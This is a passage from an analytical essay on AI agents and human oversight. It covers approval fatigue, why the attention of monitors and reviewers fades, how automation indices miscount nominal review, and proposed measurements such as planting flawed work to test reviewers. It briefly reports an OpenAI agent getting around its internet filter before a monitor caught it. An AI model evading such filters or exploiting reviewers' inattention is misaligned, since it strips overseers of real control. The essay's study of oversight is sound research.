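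Earlier automation created work for people partly because each machine did only one thing. A loom, for example, could not learn to inspect cloth. A system that can learn many kinds of task might take over new ones soon after they appear, at least those that don't require physical work. Gray and Suri's book came out before such systems existed, so its examples can't settle whether this will happen. We could settle it by recording when each new human task arises and when a machine takes it over. If that interval stays at several years, their pattern is holding, but if it shrinks to weeks, people will be doing each new task only briefly.

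### In the loop but adding little

Gray and Suri worry about human work that nobody sees, but a person can also be visibly in the loop and contribute almost nothing.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this comes about in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think the human operator is slow and unreliable. They then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate and the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens.

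Taking over is also hard. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has only monitored a plant for years may be clumsy when something unusual goes wrong and the plant needs an expert. Bainbridge noticed that the first automated plants worked as well as they did because the people monitoring them had once run them by hand. Later operators would lack that experience. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, no operator can check in real time that its decisions are correct.

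Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents. They argue that people get worse at oversight by doing it. Users who approve one request after another stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Programmers take an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. People who have always used agents may never learn the subject well enough to spot mistakes. Developers also train models partly on human feedback, so if tired users approve bad work, the next model may learn to produce more of it.

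Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies, many of which concern essay writing or older kinds of automation. There is still little evidence that using agents erodes expert researchers' skill. The paper's argument about attention is much harder to dismiss because it rests on decades of research.

A rough calculation shows how much a reviewer's attention matters. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are bad. A fresh, careful reviewer who catches 60% of the bad ones lets 8 through, while a bored reviewer who catches 10% lets 18 through. The work would count as AL4 in both cases because a person reviewed every proposal, so an index of automation levels would be the same whether the reviewer was useful or nearly useless.

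Some of the figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect point in this direction. They cite a trial in which people followed an AI agent's recommendation 86% of the time when researchers had secretly assigned the agent an option to favour. That figure needs to be compared with the choices of people who had no agent, since most participants might have preferred the same option anyway. Pistillo and colleagues also estimate that human reviewers see less than 0.01% of agents' activity inside the leading companies. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers checking 50 a week would need 100 weeks to finish, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

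Human review still has some effect. In September, an OpenAI agent got around its internet filter, which reportedly led to the company's pause. A monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that. The agent was free to continue until then, but it could have gone on for longer if nobody had stopped it.

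Nominal oversight makes an AI system look more dependent on people than it is. This error is less familiar than the opposite one, in which hidden workers make a system look more capable than it is. If a person approves everything, the results would be almost the same without her. Her presence may still matter legally, and she may stop one disaster in ten years, but it would be a mistake to count her approvals as work the system could not have done.

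### Data that would settle the trend

The most useful measure would be the hours of human work needed to produce a research result of fixed difficulty. An independent group could collect a large set of research questions whose answers nobody has published and divide them randomly into batches. Every six months, similar teams would answer one batch using the best AI systems of the time. Specialists would judge the quality of the answers without knowing how each was produced. If the human hours per acceptable answer fell from 100 to 50 to 25, the human share would be shrinking. If they fell to 20 and stayed there, people would still be contributing something that better models had not replaced.

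The hours would have to come from activity logs, since the programmers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether they had become faster. They should also be divided into choosing the question, designing experiments, writing code, and reviewing and approving. If the total held steady while coding hours vanished and reviewing hours grew, that would support Gray and Suri. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends larger samples and finer-grained answers for Anthropic's staff surveys, which would improve the surveys but not make them a substitute for activity logs.

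To find out what the remaining hours contribute, the group could let the agents choose the next experiment themselves, with nobody correcting them, in a random half of the projects. If the results were as good as in the other half, people weren't needed for that part of the job. An established method can test reviewers without removing them. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays and records how often they notice. A company could plant flawed code or a flawed research proposal in the same way and count how many its reviewers reject. According to Pistillo and colleagues, testers have done this with AI monitors, but nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

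Several companies would have to use the same definitions. OpenAI currently reports agents' success rates by type of task, while Anthropic reports automation levels as overall shares, so readers cannot tell which company relies more on its researchers. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making reports like Anthropic's compulsory. McCandlish's objection to openness would be weaker here than it was for METR's report, because a competitor could not learn how to train a better model from a count of human hours or of planted errors that reviewers missed.
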